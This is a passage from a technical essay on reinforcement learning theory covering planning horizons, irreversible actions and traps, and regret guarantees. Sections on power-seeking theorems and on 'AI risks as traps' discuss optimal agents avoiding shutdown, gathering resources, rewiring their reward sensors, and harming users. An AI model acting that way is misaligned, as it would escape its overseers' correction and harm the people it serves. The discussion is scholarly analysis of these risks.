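and it holds with probability at least 1−δ. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some transition probabilities, given the known rewards. The loss is in total discounted reward and can be at most H_eval.

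The term H_eval − H is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The other term is the cost of trusting a faulty model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon and falls only with the square root of the amount of data. For ten states, two actions, H_eval = 100 and δ = 0.05, and with all 1,024 policies counted at every horizon, the bound comes out as follows:

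| Observations per action and state | H = 10 | H = 30 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 | 117 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 85 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 91 | 75 | 52 |

The best of the three horizons rises from 10 to 30 to 100 as the data increase. The numbers themselves are of little practical use. A loss can never exceed 100, so the entries of 100 or more guarantee nothing, and real planners do well with far less data.

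Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a short horizon by analogy with overfitting, in which a model is complex enough to fit the noise in its data. If γ = 0 and no two actions tie, the only candidate is the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state, and errors in the estimated transitions cannot affect it. As γ grows, more policies become candidates. In the example with ten states and two actions, their theorem guarantees at least 256 candidates at a large enough γ if some states offer less reward than others. A planner with more candidates is more likely to choose one that looks good only because of errors in the model. Lowering γ is therefore a form of regularisation, which means restricting a model so that it fits less noise.

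Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of candidates. To prove this, we can slow down any environment so that, on each step, nothing happens with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10/11, a planner with a horizon of 100 ranks policies in the slowed environment exactly as a planner with a horizon of 10 ranks them in the original. Any policy optimal in some environment at the shorter horizon is therefore also optimal in some environment at the longer one.

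Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and estimated models of them from 5 to 50 random runs of ten steps each. They evaluated the resulting policies with a discount factor of 0.99. The best γ for planning was on average well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. They also tested a search algorithm on a rock-collecting task in which the simulator was accurate but the algorithm could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

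These experiments provide little evidence about permanent mistakes. In the random MDPs, each action can lead to any of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so dead ends are extremely unlikely. In the forest example, an owner whose γ_eval is 0.99 but who plans with γ = 0.9 cuts down the forest and collects 1 instead of 5, even with a perfect model. A low γ reduces the weight of all distant consequences, including those the agent knows well, such as bare ground staying bare.

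### Horizons that grow with experience

If the right horizon depends on the amount of data, a learning agent might start with a short one and lengthen it. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) analyses an agent that does this in a single run without resets. The agent keeps a table of estimated action values. To encourage exploration, it starts the estimates high and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Its effective horizon after t steps is roughly the fifth root of t.

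The fifth root comes from balancing two losses, much as in the bound of Jiang and colleagues. An agent that plans over a horizon τ loses an amount proportional to 1/τ per step because it ignores what comes later. Errors in its estimates add a loss of roughly τ^(3/2)/√T per step over a run of T steps. A longer horizon reduces the first loss and increases the second, and the two are of equal size when τ = T^(1/5).

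This means the agent needs a lot of experience before it plans over a long horizon. The middle column below gives the amount for each horizon. Dong and colleagues suspect that a better agent could be faster, but they conjecture that in some environments any agent needs about τ³ steps. The last column gives that number.

| Effective horizon τ | Steps needed by the agent, τ⁵ | Conjectured minimum, τ³ |
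|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 1 billion |

At one action per second, the agent reaches a horizon of 10 after about 28 hours and a horizon of 100 after about 317 years. Dong and colleagues concede that the rate "may be onerously slow".

Dong and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a longer horizon with a service station. Each customer pays $1. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step, while slow service is free and finishes each step with probability one half. New customers are certain to arrive if each of the last dozen waited only one step, and otherwise they arrive about a tenth of the time. Always using fast service earns $0.50 per step, and always using slow service earns about $0.09. An agent that only occasionally tries fast service pays for it without attracting more customers, and two simpler agents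 in the comparison never stopped using slow service. The agent with the growing horizon eventually learned that its speed affected demand, but only after Dong and colleagues tuned its schedule. With the schedule used in their proof, it took a very long time to improve.

The guarantee is supposed to cover any environment, but it depends on the reward averaging time of the policy used for comparison. This is the smallest τ such that, from every possible history, the policy's average reward over T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average. In the forest, the policy of never cutting has a long-run average of 0.05, but from any history in which the forest is already gone, its average is 0. This gap never closes, so the averaging time is infinite. Only policies with a long-run average of zero have a finite averaging time, so the guarantee compares the agent with policies that end with the forest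 gone.

The schedule is also dangerous in such an environment. The agent starts with a horizon of one step, at which cutting is clearly better, and does not reach a horizon of 20 until it has taken more than three million actions. A horizon that grows with experience is shortest when the agent knows least, and lengthening it later does not undo a permanent mistake made early on.

### How much prediction can help

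Some of the future may be impossible to predict however much data an agent has. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that this limits the advantage a highly skilled planner can have over a less skilled one. Forecast error grows with distance into the future until the forecast is no better than a simple rule, such as the average temperature for the season. Skill helps mainly at intermediate ranges, because almost anyone can predict well at short range and nobody can beat the simple rule at very long range. In weather forecasting, the most computationally demanding methods are useful from days to weeks ahead.

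In a chaotic system, the returns to forecasting skill diminish quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely delays the error from reaching a given size by only about 3.3 days, and measuring them a thousand times more precisely delays it by about ten.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2, although Barak and Edelman think executives' work involves longer horizons. This is weak evidence, because boards do not choose executives by test score and the test may not measure whatever makes someone good at strategy.

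Critics of the essay replied that many important quantities do not behave like the weather. When a chaotic system settles into a stable pattern, its starting point stops mattering, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so an early advantage can last or compound. A small gain in foresight can also decide a contest, for example when one army can forecast the weather a day further ahead than the other. A commenter on the essay cited the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for which Richard Hamilton set out a long-term programme that Grigori Perelman later completed.

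A defender of the essay could answer the first reply by saying that simple rules may predict slow trends about as well as complicated models, so a cleverer planner would still gain little. That may often be true. In the forest, for example, nobody needs a sophisticated model to know that bare ground yields nothing, even if next year's harvest is unpredictable.

But the forest also shows that the argument is about planning skill, not about how far ahead an agent should care. The rule "do not cut" is simple, but it is right only because the agent counts at least 20 steps of fruit. A planner has to predict how the results of its options differ, not the future in detail, and that difference can be easiest to predict when one option is irreversible.

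### Does length itself make learning hard?

In a separate claim about learning, Barak and Edelman argue that if every step may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a distant reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. For example, suppose a lock has 20 positions, and at each one the agent chooses between two actions. One action moves the agent to the next position, and the other ends the attempt. If the only reward comes after the last position, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts.

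An agent that learns from its failures does much better. If it recognises each position and remembers which action failed there, it fails at most once at each position, or 20 times in all. Suppose the lock returns to its first position after the twentieth, and the agent must keep going round for a million steps to earn its reward. The task is now 50,000 times longer, but the agent still fails at most 20 times, because it has nothing new to learn after the first round.

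Horizon-free results extend this idea to finite MDPs with random transitions. The agent acts in episodes of H steps and starts afresh after each one. The total reward in an episode is at most 1, and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Researchers had expected the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy to grow as some power of H. In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved that it need grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of H. Increasing H from a thousand to a million doubles its logarithm, whereas a requirement proportional to H would grow a thousandfold.

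Zhang, Ji and Du (2021), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, gave an efficient algorithm for environments with S states and A actions. When the number of episodes K is large, its total regret is about √(SAK), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten states, two actions and a million episodes, that is roughly 0.004 per episode, before those factors. The same researchers removed the remaining dependence on the horizon H in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022), but the new bound grows with higher powers of S and A.

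The limit on total reward is essential, because without it the possible loss would grow with the length of the episode. With the limit, small errors at many steps cannot add up to a loss greater than 1. The fixed transition probabilities also matter, because they give the agent repeated chances to observe the same transitions during a long episode. If the probabilities changed at every step, the agent would have to learn 1,000 separate tables for an episode of 1,000 steps.

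In this setting, length alone is not the main statistical obstacle. This is consistent with the high data requirements that Dong and colleagues found, because they count steps rather than episodes and their agent has to learn in one continuous run.

Resets limit the loss from any failure to one episode's reward and return the agent to the start with what it has learned. Barak and Edelman note that a chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, while an agent acting in the world usually cannot. Without resets, the agent can fail at the lock only once instead of 20 times, because its first wrong action ends its only attempt. If it starts with no information about which actions are right, its chance of opening the lock is again about one in a million.

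## Irreversible transitions and traps

An agent that makes a wrong move on the lock without resets can never try again, and it can never earn the reward. An irreversible action can cause one of these losses without the other. In Sokoban, for example, the player can push boxes but cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there permanently, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. The push makes the level unsolvable unless the corner is a target, in which case it does no harm.

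A box against a long wall with no target along it can also never reach a target, although this is harder to see because the player can still push it along the wall. A player who pushes a box the wrong way in open space usually loses only the moves needed to walk round it and push it back.

### Losing the way back and losing value

A transition is irreversible in state if the agent cannot get back to where it was. It is irreversible in value if the best long-run value the agent can attain has fallen for good. A small MDP with four rooms shows how the two come apart:

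- Home gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent can stay there or move to any of the other rooms.
- The annex also gives 1 per step, but its door locks behind the agent.
- The pit gives nothing. Each step the agent tries to climb out, and it succeeds with probability 1/100, which takes it home.
- The cellar gives 0.3 per step and has no way out.

An agent that enters the annex cannot return to its earlier states, but it loses nothing by entering. It can reverse a jump into the pit by climbing out, but the climb takes 100 steps on average, and an agent with a short horizon may give little weight to getting home eventually.

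Kosoy separates these cases by letting the discount factor γ approach 1. In this limit, the best normalised value V(s) tends to V⁰(s), and the action value Q(s, a) tends to Q⁰(s, a). The safe actions in a state are those with the highest Q⁰. Any other action is a trap, and the state it leads to is also called a trap.

For the four rooms, the value of the pit follows from the Bellman equation, V(pit) = γ[0.01·V(home) + 0.99·V(pit)]. Since V(home) = 1, this gives V(pit) = 0.01γ/(1−0.99γ), which approaches 1 as γ does. So V⁰ is 1 for home, the annex and the pit, and 0.3 for the cellar. The actions available at home have these values:

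| Action at home | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit Q⁰ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | safe |
| Enter the annex | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | safe |
| Jump into the pit | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1 | safe |
| Enter the cellar | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.3 | trap |

The pit is safe because it reduces the agent's total reward by only a finite amount. If an agent can return to its earlier state in N steps on average, the mistake reduces its normalised value by at most N(1−γ), which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. In this limit, an action can be a trap only if there is some chance that the agent will never get back. Not every such action is a trap, as the annex shows.

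No single safe action prevents the agent from doing well in the long run, but an agent that takes only safe actions can still do badly forever. Jumping into the pit is safe, for example, but an agent that does so every time it gets home earns about 0.01 per step, much less than it would in the cellar. Among the safe actions, only staying and entering the annex are Blackwell-optimal.

The definition also has an odd consequence when ruin is unavoidable. In the version of Kosoy's two-state example where even the better action leads to the worthless state with probability 0.01, V⁰ is zero everywhere. Neither action can lower it, so both count as safe, including the one that goes to the worthless state immediately. At any γ between 0 and 1, however, the agent should still prefer to delay ruin.

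### Classes of MDP and the diameter

Theorists usually classify MDPs by their transitions alone. In a communicating MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other. A weakly communicating MDP is the same, except that it may also have states that the agent will eventually leave for good whatever it does, such as a starting state it can never re-enter. Multichain MDPs are the general class, in which the agent may have a choice between parts of the environment that do not connect.

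The diameter is the largest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest policy. If home and the pit are the only states, the diameter is 100, because the slowest trip is the climb out. The diameter is infinite if any state is unreachable from another.

| Rooms in the MDP | Class | Diameter | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, pit | communicating | 100 | none |
| Porch, home, pit | weakly communicating | infinite | none |
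| Home, annex, pit | multichain | infinite | none |
| Home, annex, pit, cellar | multichain | infinite | entering the cellar |

Communicating and weakly communicating MDPs cannot contain traps, since the agent can recover from any mistake in finite expected time. Whether a multichain MDP contains traps depends on the rewards. If the annex gave a reward of 0.9 per step instead of 1, its door would become a trap without any change to the transitions.

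*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses "irreversible transitions" and "traps" as synonyms and describes communicating MDPs as those without them. This usage is looser than the definition by limits, under which home, annex and pit together contain an irreversible transition but no trap. The looser usage does little harm when an agent doesn't yet know the rewards that follow an irreversible transition, because it then has to treat the transition as a possible trap.

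### Quasi-traps

Kosoy calls costly but reversible mistakes quasi-traps, because they look like traps on short timescales. At γ = 0.9, the pit is worth less than half as much as the cellar. The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.977, an effective horizon of about 44 steps, and the pit is better only above that value. An agent with a horizon of 10 steps would therefore choose the cellar, accepting a permanent loss of 0.7 per step to avoid the 100-step climb out of the pit.

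Quasi-traps matter for learning theory because many regret bounds grow with the diameter or a similar quantity. Suppose the environment contains a second pit from which the agent escapes with probability one in a million per step. The diameter rises from 100 to a million, and any bound proportional to it grows by a factor of 10,000, even if no sensible learner would go near the second pit. Kosoy considers such bounds unsatisfactory because they are determined by the worst possible mistake.

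Kosoy's own regret bound uses a measure that is less sensitive to one-way doors. This measure is the steepest rate at which any state's best normalised value changes as γ goes to 1. She notes that multiplying it by 1−γ gives an approximate limit on the loss from a non-fatal error. In the four-room MDP, the values of home, the annex and the cellar do not depend on γ, and the slope for the pit approaches 100. The measure is therefore 100, although the diameter is infinite. At γ = 0.999 it limits the loss from a reversible mistake to about 0.1, and jumping into the pit loses 0.09. The measure solves the locked-door problem but not the quasi-trap problem, because adding the second pit would still raise it to a million.

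### What a planner does when it knows the way is one-way

Whether an irreversible transition is a trap depends on what the agent values. A planner that knows both the transitions and its rewards has no special reason to keep other states reachable. If the cellar gave a reward of 1 and the other rooms gave 0.3 or less, the planner would go to the cellar at once and lose nothing by being unable to leave, whereas entering the annex would trap it.

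Staying at home would be safe under either set of rewards, because an action that leaves the state unchanged can never be a trap. The agent can still do everything on the next step that it could have done before. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result, that at γ = 1 staying put preserves at least as much ability to achieve a range of goals as any other action. But an agent that stays at home forever when the cellar gives a reward of 1 receives only 0.3, even though it has made no irreversible mistake.

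*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which way a far-sighted planner is likely to go when the environment is known but the agent's rewards are not. It fixes the transitions and varies the reward function. In its main example, an agent can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and it cannot come back from any of them. In the right room it can stay in either of two states, while in the left room it can stay in only one and visit the other at most every second step. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever.

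They measure the agent's power in a state by the average, over many reward functions, of the best value it can attain from there, excluding the reward for its current state. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 1/2, the average of one draw. A resting state in the right room scores 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The resting state in the left room scores 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can collect a better reward in the other state only on every other step.

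Their theorems do not rely on this distribution. They apply to any reward function and cover every way of permuting its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal, in their sense, if at least as many permutations favour it as favour its rival. Whenever a permutation makes the left room better than the right, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the right room better. The right room also has an option with no counterpart on the left, so choosing the right room tends to be optimal.

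For discount factors below 1, this argument requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including the timing of each visit. Few environments have this symmetry. The main theorem relaxes the requirement by comparing only where the agent can end up in the long run, but it applies to agents that maximise average reward. When such agents must choose between mutually exclusive branches, they tend to take the one with more possible long-run outcomes. In Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available, so staying alive is better for most reward functions.

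Turner and colleagues leave discount factors slightly below 1 to future work. For a single reward function, a planner with a discount factor γ above the Blackwell threshold also maximises average reward. But the threshold depends on the rewards, so there may be no single γ that works for all reward functions.

The agent tends to take the branch with more options beyond it, even when both branches are irreversible, so the theorem does not imply a preference for reversible actions. The theorem also doesn't determine the agent's route, and Turner and colleagues point out that in some environments gaining power can be a detour for most reward functions. It assumes an optimal policy and a finite, fully observed environment.

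### Objections to counting reward functions

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a thought experiment to challenge the step from counting to prediction. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If a defender accepts this, the danger from agents that avoid shutdown is easy to remedy. She could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally, but then we can no longer infer much about what the agent will do from the number of states.

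This objection seems right to me as far as prediction goes, and it applies beyond shutdown.

The number of states in a model is partly the modeller's choice. For example, recording the hour at which a machine was switched off turns one shutdown state into 24 without changing the machine.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a given agent from permuted rewards, because the agent acts on the rewards it has. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal robots tend not to break a vase straight away, because doing so removes options. But a robot rewarded only for reaching the far door has no reason to spare the vase. The reward functions that favor waiting are largely permutations that reward a room with a vase differently from a room with fragments, and nobody may ever build a robot with those rewards. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good rewards and that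 some permutations are likelier than others, but add that avoiding the bad ones may be hard.

They also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that the theorems do not establish this, because an agent can seek a better position from which to benefit people.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited claim without assuming discounted rewards. He considers agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes, with utilities drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome. Such an agent is more likely to choose one action than another if the first leaves open every probability distribution over outcomes that the second does, and more. It is therefore more likely to keep a tool than to destroy it for nothing, since destroying it is irreversible and only closes options.

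Most real choices close some options and open others, and in these cases counting the options can mislead. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between probabilities of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for the same outcomes. Down has more options, but an agent prefers up if it likes outcome 1 better than outcome 2, and down if it likes outcome 2 better. The extra option helps only agents that would have gone down anyway, so an agent is equally likely to go up or down.

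### Other agents' memories

Kosoy observes that traps are an especially acute problem when an environment contains other agents, because their memories are part of the environment's state. If nothing can erase those memories, the agent can never return to the state before a broken promise, even if it restores everything else. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that allowing memories to be erased would cause different problems for conventional learning theory.

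A permanent memory of an action does not always make the action a trap. Suppose two traders each earn 0.6 per round while they trade honestly. If one cheats, she earns 1 in that round, but her partner then retaliates and she earns 0.2 per round. If the partner never forgives her, cheating has a normalised value of 1−0.8γ, where γ is the discount factor. This approaches 0.2 as γ approaches 1, so cheating is a trap, although a trader with γ below 0.5 would still prefer it. If the partner retaliates for ten rounds and then resumes honest trade, cheating is only a quasi-trap, even if he remembers it for the rest of his life.

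### AI risks as traps

Kosoy also argues that traps are central to the idea of AI risk, with examples including attacks on the user, corruption of the input or reward channel, and harmful self-modification. An agent that kills its user cannot undo the harm. An agent that replaces its own goal may be physically able to restore the old one, but it no longer has a reason to. Describing goal replacement as an MDP requires including the agent's program in the state, which gives up the usual separation between agent and environment.

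Whether a transition is a trap also depends on whose standard of value one uses, as corruption of the reward channel shows. Suppose an agent can rewire its reward sensor to read 1 permanently, while doing its intended task gives readings of 0.8. Judged by the readings, rewiring is the best action, and permanently sealing the sensor against tampering is a trap. Rewiring is a trap only if value means whatever the sensor was supposed to measure. The formalism can express either standard, but it does not determine which one the agent should use. Shutdown is ambiguous in the same way, since it may be a trap under the agent's reward function but irreversible and harmless under its user's.

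Some serious harms are not traps by any standard of this kind. An accident that wipes out a century of reward but allows a full recovery has no effect on the limit as γ approaches 1, so the action that causes it counts as safe. An action that permanently loses 0.001 reward per step is a trap, yet most people would choose it over the accident if each step were a day and the horizon were 100 years.

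## Why regret guarantees fail when mistakes are permanent

In Kosoy's two-state example, an agent that knows the transition table stays in state 1 and has no regret at any horizon. Suppose instead that the agent knows everything except which action is which. In environment 1, action a keeps it in state 1, and action b moves it to state 2 permanently. In environment 2, the effects are swapped, so a is the ruinous action. The agent considers the two environments equally likely.

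### Two environments that no agent can learn

The best policy has a normalised value of 1 in either environment. The agent starts in state 1, so it earns a reward of 1 on its first step whatever it does, and that step has a weight of 1−γ. If its first action is the ruinous one, it earns nothing afterwards, so its value is 1−γ and its regret is γ. If its first action is harmless, it can tell from still being in state 1 which environment it is in, and can then act optimally with zero regret.

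Let p be the probability that the agent starts with a. Its expected regret is then at least (1−p)γ in environment 1 and pγ in environment 2, so its Bayesian regret is at least

½(1−p)γ + ½pγ = γ/2

for every p. This is 0.45 at γ = 0.9, 0.495 at γ = 0.99 and 0.4995 at γ = 0.999. A prior is learnable only if some algorithm brings this figure to zero as γ approaches 1, and here it approaches 1/2. The result is the same if all rewards count equally over T steps. The wrong action costs T−1, so the agent loses (T−1)/2 on average, or nearly half of everything it could have earned.

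The agent learns exactly which environment it is in after a single step, so slow learning does not cause the regret. With ten actions of which only one is harmless, the average regret rises to 0.9γ. If the agent is 99% sure that a is harmless, the average falls to 0.01γ but does not vanish, and the regret in the unlikely environment is still γ. A prior with traps can still be learnable, for example, if a sign in state 1 shows which action to avoid.

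In 2005, Marcus Hutter published an example in which a mistake is permanent. In the version in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, one action leads to a reward of 0 forever and the other to a reward of 1 forever. Leike uses it to show that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

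Any theorem that guarantees vanishing regret must therefore exclude such pairs of environments. Prior knowledge or help from an adviser can exclude them. Most of the theory instead assumes that no mistake is permanent, or defines regret so that permanent mistakes hardly count.

### Why exploration makes matters worse

Many learning algorithms follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent picks, from all the models consistent with the data, the one in which it could earn the most reward, and acts as if that model were true. This works well for slot machines because if a machine is worse than the agent hoped, the agent finds out and has lost only one pull.

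Suppose an agent is in a room that gives a reward of 0.9 per step, next to a door it has never opened. If it goes through the door, it will receive 1 per step forever with probability 0.01, or nothing forever with probability 0.99, so its expected reward is 0.01 per step. An optimistic agent goes through anyway, because its data don't rule out the better outcome. If it then receives nothing, it learns that it was wrong but can't go back and use what it learned.

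Random exploration is no safer. Suppose the agent in the two-state example chooses the harmless action first, but acts at random on 1% of later steps. Half of those random actions are ruinous, so the chance that it is still in state 1 after 1,000 steps is about 0.7%. Kosoy points out that algorithms with vanishing regret in sufficiently general trap-free environments end up in every trap they encounter because they explore in this way.

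Exploring less and less over time does not always solve this problem. If the agent acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, its chance of surviving a million steps is still only about 1 in 1,800. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the same schedule can explore too little to learn a different environment, one whose important features appear at exponentially growing intervals.

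### Episodes with resets

If the environment returns to its initial state after every H steps, the agent can find out which action is ruinous without losing much reward. A wrong first choice loses H−1 in the first episode and nothing later. With 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, the expected loss is 49.5 out of a possible 100,000.

A reset works only if it restores everything that matters, which is possible in a video game but not in an operating theatre. Resets also do not reduce the number of failures. If nine of ten actions are ruinous, the agent fails 4.5 times on average before it finds the harmless one. Kosoy objects that, under such guarantees, many fatal mistakes during training count as acceptable.

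Training in a simulator lets an agent make mistakes without doing damage. If the simulator models the two actions correctly, the agent will know which to take in the real environment, but if it swaps their outcomes, the agent will take the ruinous action on its first real step with full confidence. Kosoy doubts that simulators capture enough detail for tasks such as surgery, and Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations that its training did not include. For a machine in a closed factory, though, a good simulator may cover every trap.

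### Environments in which a way back always exists

Another way to restore guarantees is to assume that the MDP is communicating, so that the agent can get from any state to any other. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an optimistic algorithm for this case, UCRL2, that learns in one continuous run without resets. It works as follows:

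1. From its records so far, the agent estimates the rewards and transition probabilities, with a margin of error for each.
2. It considers every MDP within those margins and finds the one with the highest attainable average reward.
3. It follows a nearly optimal policy for that MDP until it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. Then it returns to the first step.

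The agent needs to know the states and actions but not the diameter D. With probability at least 1−δ, its total regret after T steps in an MDP with S states and A actions is at most

34·D·S·√( A·T·ln(T/δ) )

This grows more slowly than T, so regret per step goes to zero. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP with these values of S, A and D in which its expected regret is at least

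0.015·√( D·S·A·T )

provided that S and A are at least 10, D is not very small, and T is at least DSA. The diameter appears in both bounds because a poor action may take the agent into a bad part of the environment, from which it may need up to D steps to return. For ten states, ten actions and δ = 0.05, the following table gives the number of steps needed to bring regret per step down to 0.01:

| Diameter | Steps after which UCRL2's bound guarantees it | Steps before which no algorithm can guarantee it |
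|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4 × 10¹⁵ | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 225,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 225 million |

The middle column gives worst-case guarantees, not predictions. A later algorithm lowers the upper bound to the same order as the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can eliminate the values in the right-hand column, which grow in proportion to the diameter.

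The lower bound also shows that regret guarantees can fail even when there is always a way back, if its length has no limit. For any algorithm and any large T, there is a communicating MDP with D = T/(SA) in which the algorithm's regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT) = 0.015T. This is an average loss of at least 0.015 in reward per step. Guarantees therefore need the way back to be short compared with the horizon.

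An agent that has not yet returned to state 1 cannot tell from experience whether a way back exists. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 1,000 attempts in a row will fail with 99.9% probability, so the agent learns almost nothing from those failures. Because UCRL2 is optimistic under uncertainty and finite data never exclude a small chance of return, an agent running it in state 2 will keep planning for an average reward of about 1, however long it has gone without reward.

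*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* dismisses the assumption that there are no traps as obviously false in the real world, where jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. Cohen and colleagues consider it more dangerous than most false but useful assumptions. They explain that an algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise has a different distribution, whereas a trap can make an algorithm designed without traps in mind fail completely, because it disregards the kind of event that causes the failure.

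### Recoverable environments

The communicating assumption is stronger than necessary. An agent that locks itself in an annex with the same reward as home can't go back, but it has lost nothing. Leike defines a weaker condition that concerns value instead of states. It compares an agent that follows any policy, however bad, for t−1 steps and then switches to the best policy with an agent that follows the best policy from the beginning. The environment is recoverable if the largest possible gap between their expected future values goes to zero as t grows.

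The two-state example fails this test because the worst policy reaches state 2 by step 2, and the gap is 1 from then on. But if even the better action leads to state 2 with a small probability, the environment passes, because every agent ends up there and the gap closes. Like the definition of a safe action, the test excludes ruin that no agent can avoid.

For the gap to vanish, the value an agent loses through a mistake must shrink toward zero as the mistake occurs later, and whether it does depends on discounting. In an environment that consists only of home and the pit, which takes 100 steps on average to leave, an agent with γ = 0.99 loses about half of its future value by being in the pit. It loses just as much at step 1,000,000 as at step 10, since its horizon never changes. Under ordinary discounting with a fixed γ, this environment is therefore not recoverable, although it looks harmless.

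Leike shows that the difficulty disappears if the effective horizon grows without limit. One suitable scheme gives the reward at step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t. The agent's horizon at step t is then roughly 2√t steps:

| Step t | Approximate horizon | Share of future value lost by being in the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.05% |

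With a growing horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent observes only part of the state. But no horizon schedule can make a trap recoverable. If the agent can never leave a state that gives no reward, a longer horizon only adds more time without reward.

In a recoverable environment, vanishing regret follows from asymptotic optimality, a weaker property that only requires the agent to eventually act as well as possible from its current situation. The discount weights must also decrease steadily, and the horizon must grow more slowly than the time step t, because an agent with a faster-growing horizon might spend a fixed share of its time exploring. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment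 over an effective horizon, and then draws again. The result gives no rate of convergence, so we cannot use it to determine how long the agent will do badly.

### Judging the agent from where it stands

Asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced in 2011, does not itself require a recoverable environment. It is defined by the gap, after each history, between the best value any policy could obtain from that point on and the value the agent's own policy obtains. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time goes to zero.

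In the two-state example, an agent can meet the strong standard by always taking a. This is optimal throughout in environment 1. In environment 2, the gap is γ before the first step and zero afterwards. Every action in state 2 has zero value, so the agent can do no better there. Plaut and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which an agent that has gone to Hell counts as successful.

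Some definitions of regret can also miss the lasting loss from an agent's earlier choices. Jaksch and colleagues compare the agent with an optimal policy that follows its own path, and contrast this with a definition that compares the two at the states the agent visits. Under the second definition, if the discount factor γ is 0, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret, even if it never moves to the states where the good rewards are. Kosoy describes a version for episodes without real resets that compares the agent's behaviour with the best behaviour in the current episode and takes everything before that episode as given.

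Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose a more recent standard of this kind in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that MDPs, optimal policies and repeatable episodes are a poor basis for studying agents that never stop learning. They point out that a reader can never return to the state before reading a given sentence. They therefore assume almost nothing about the environment and measure how much the agent would have gained by changing its policy in the situations it actually met.

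A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as replacing it with one fixed policy. Write Rₜ for the discounted reward from step t up to some distant step t+H. The deviation regret is

ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σₜ ( E[Rₜ | deviate from t on, hₜ] − E[Rₜ | do not deviate, hₜ] )

where hₜ is the history the agent has produced without deviating. The agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this regret approaches zero for each of them.

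Suppose an agent in environment 2 always takes a, and the deviation is to take b instead. Let γ = 0.99 and H be long. Deviating at step 1 would bring a discounted reward of 100 instead of 1. From step 2 on, the reward is 0 whether or not the agent deviates. The deviation regret is therefore 99/T, which vanishes as T grows, so the agent is hindsight rational even though it lost all later reward by taking a at step 1.

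For comparison, give the agent in state 1 a third action that keeps it there but pays 0.9 instead of 1. The table compares an agent that ruins itself at once with one that always takes this third action, over 10,000 steps:

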